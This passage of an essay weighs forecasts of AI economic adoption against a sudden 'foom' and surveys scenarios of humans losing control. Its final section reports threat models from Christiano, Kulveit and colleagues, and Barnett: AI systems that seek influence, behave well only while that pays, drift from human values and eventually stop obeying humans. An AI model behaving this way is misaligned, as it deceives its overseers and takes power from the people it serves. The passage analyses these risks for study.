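A gradual takeoff doesn't guarantee that AI will replace workers first either. In *Heretical thoughts on AI*, Eli Dourado doubts that AI will do much for the economy soon. One commenter in a discussion of the essay pointed out that such doubts count against a slow takeoff with economic consequences, but not against one without them. AI could improve year after year while planning laws, professional licences and old habits kept it out of most industries. It would eventually become superintelligent while humans were still in charge.

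### How fast firms are adopting AI

Barnett's forecast is partly about how fast AI spreads through the economy compared with how fast it progresses toward a system that can foom, and there are now some figures for both. The share of American firms telling the Census Bureau that they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, or half a percentage point a month, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok in *AI and Employment* (2026). As described earlier, Anthropic reports that the share of its AI research and development that its AI systems complete with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% in about five months, or about five points a month.

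If both trends continued in a straight line, AI would do all of Anthropic's research in about fifteen months, and every American firm would be using AI in thirteen years. Neither trend will be that steady, because new technologies usually spread slowly, then fast, then slowly again, and the last part of a job is often the hardest to automate. The census also counts a bakery the same as a supermarket chain, so its figure understates how many people work for firms that use AI.

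In another way, the comparison is too favorable to Barnett, because a firm counts as using AI if it uses it for anything, while Anthropic's figure estimates how much of the work AI leads. A shop that has a chatbot write one advertisement counts, even though it has not replaced anyone. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* finds that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion are scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But a firm can scale up agents and still need nearly all of its staff.

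These figures are evidence against the order of events that Barnett expects, and they fit Davidson's order well. They aren't decisive, because a company that has automated its research may still be a long way from a system that can defeat the rest of the world. Barnett thinks so, but his forecast now has to depend more on his doubts about sudden insights and sudden jumps in computing power than on the spread of ChatGPT.

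Barnett's later statements support the same conclusion. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives his median estimate as 10 to 15 years, between 2035 and 2040, for American growth to pass 5% a year, presumably because of advanced AI. Ege Erdil, his colleague at the time, says 30 to 35 years or more. An economy growing at 5% takes fourteen years to double, which is fast for a rich country, but humans would still be a long way from retiring. If AI companies finish automating their research around 2030, Barnett's median leaves at least five years in which a superintelligence could appear while the economy looked fairly normal. His forecast holds only if none appears in those years.

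Barnett does expect much faster growth after that, or at least thinks it has a decent chance of happening. *Explosive Growth Bet* describes his bet with Ted Sanders, which he wins if world output or energy consumption in some year before 2043 exceeds its previous peak by more than 30%. At that rate the economy doubles in a little over two and a half years. A win wouldn't show whether automation comes before foom, since a superintelligence might cause the growth.

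Barnett has also written that he finds detailed scenario forecasts "less meaningful and even misleading" the further ahead they go, because they suggest more confidence in one path than he has. That caution seems wise, and it also applies to his own forecast, which depends on the order of two events that nobody has seen.

### Losing control without a foom

If Barnett is right that AI will replace human workers before a superintelligence appears, there will be no foom, because humans will already have lost control some other way. He describes one way this could happen in a separate sketch of how AI might go wrong. AI gradually improves and takes over the work, and people retire because their labour isn't worth much. They keep their titles but hand over the real decisions. At first nearly all the AIs are content to work for humans, although their values differ slightly from ours. Those values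 then drift through competition and something like cultural change, until the AIs decide to stop listening to humans. Every step could be peaceful and legal, and no single system has to outgrow the rest.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) develop this kind of story in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without people. A government that needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers has to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably willing. If AI can do all of that work, that need disappears, and people's votes and purchases may also lose influence.

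The same thing happens on a smaller scale in countries that depend on oil revenue. A ruler funded by oil has less reason to listen to the public than one funded by taxes. Kulveit and colleagues add that the losses reinforce each other, because whoever has the money can shape the laws and the news, which then affect who gets the money. They argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence this way without any AI planning it, and they count that as an existential catastrophe.

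They may underestimate how much people could do while humans still make the laws. If wages were collapsing, for example, a parliament could give every citizen shares in the AI companies, which many voters would like. But it would have to act early, while ministers still depended on voters.

Christiano describes two ways of losing control in *What failure looks like* (2019). In the first, AI makes us much better at pursuing goals we can measure, and the goals we can't measure fall behind. A police force that uses AI to reduce reported crime may do so by discouraging people from reporting it, and a company may raise its recorded profits without making anything people value. The measurements improve in both cases, and eventually nobody understands the system well enough to fix it.

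In the second scenario, training produces some AI systems that seek influence because influence helps them do well in training. They behave well as long as that benefits them. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack causes a few automated systems to malfunction, their failures disrupt others, and the disruption spreads faster than people can contain it. This ending is sudden and may come while humans are still formally in charge. It counts as a foom only if the systems act as one agent, because otherwise no single agent has outgrown everyone else.

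Hanson agrees that humans will probably lose control eventually, but this bothers him much less. He says every generation has slowly lost control of the world to the next. Old people can save enough for a comfortable retirement, but they no longer rule, and wills and contracts haven't changed that. He thinks it would be very hard for the present generation to control all future ones, and not obviously worth doing. In *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanania reports that Hanson expects artificial life to conquer the earth eventually and thinks it is unlikely to resemble us much. Hanania still finds him far more optimistic than Yudkowsky, partly because this need not happen in our lifetime.

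Hanson concludes that the main reasons for society at large to worry about AI now are foom and the wish to control future generations. This conclusion gives too little weight to the worries of Kulveit and Christiano. A person can be happy for her grandchildren to run the world and still object to starving in old age. Human workers pay for pensions partly because the retired are their parents and because they expect to grow old themselves, but an AI that will never age or retire would need some other reason to care about us.

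Barnett's attitude is closer to Hanson's than to Kulveit's, although his own sketch ends badly. He argues that people overlook the losses from delaying AI, which he considers "quite massive", and that a moratorium is plainly unjustified if it only leads to the policies we would have adopted anyway. He would rather ensure that the AIs that succeed us share our interests and can deal with whatever comes after them. Under his forecast, people would have to do this before they lost their positions, while those AIs were still products that companies were selling to each other.
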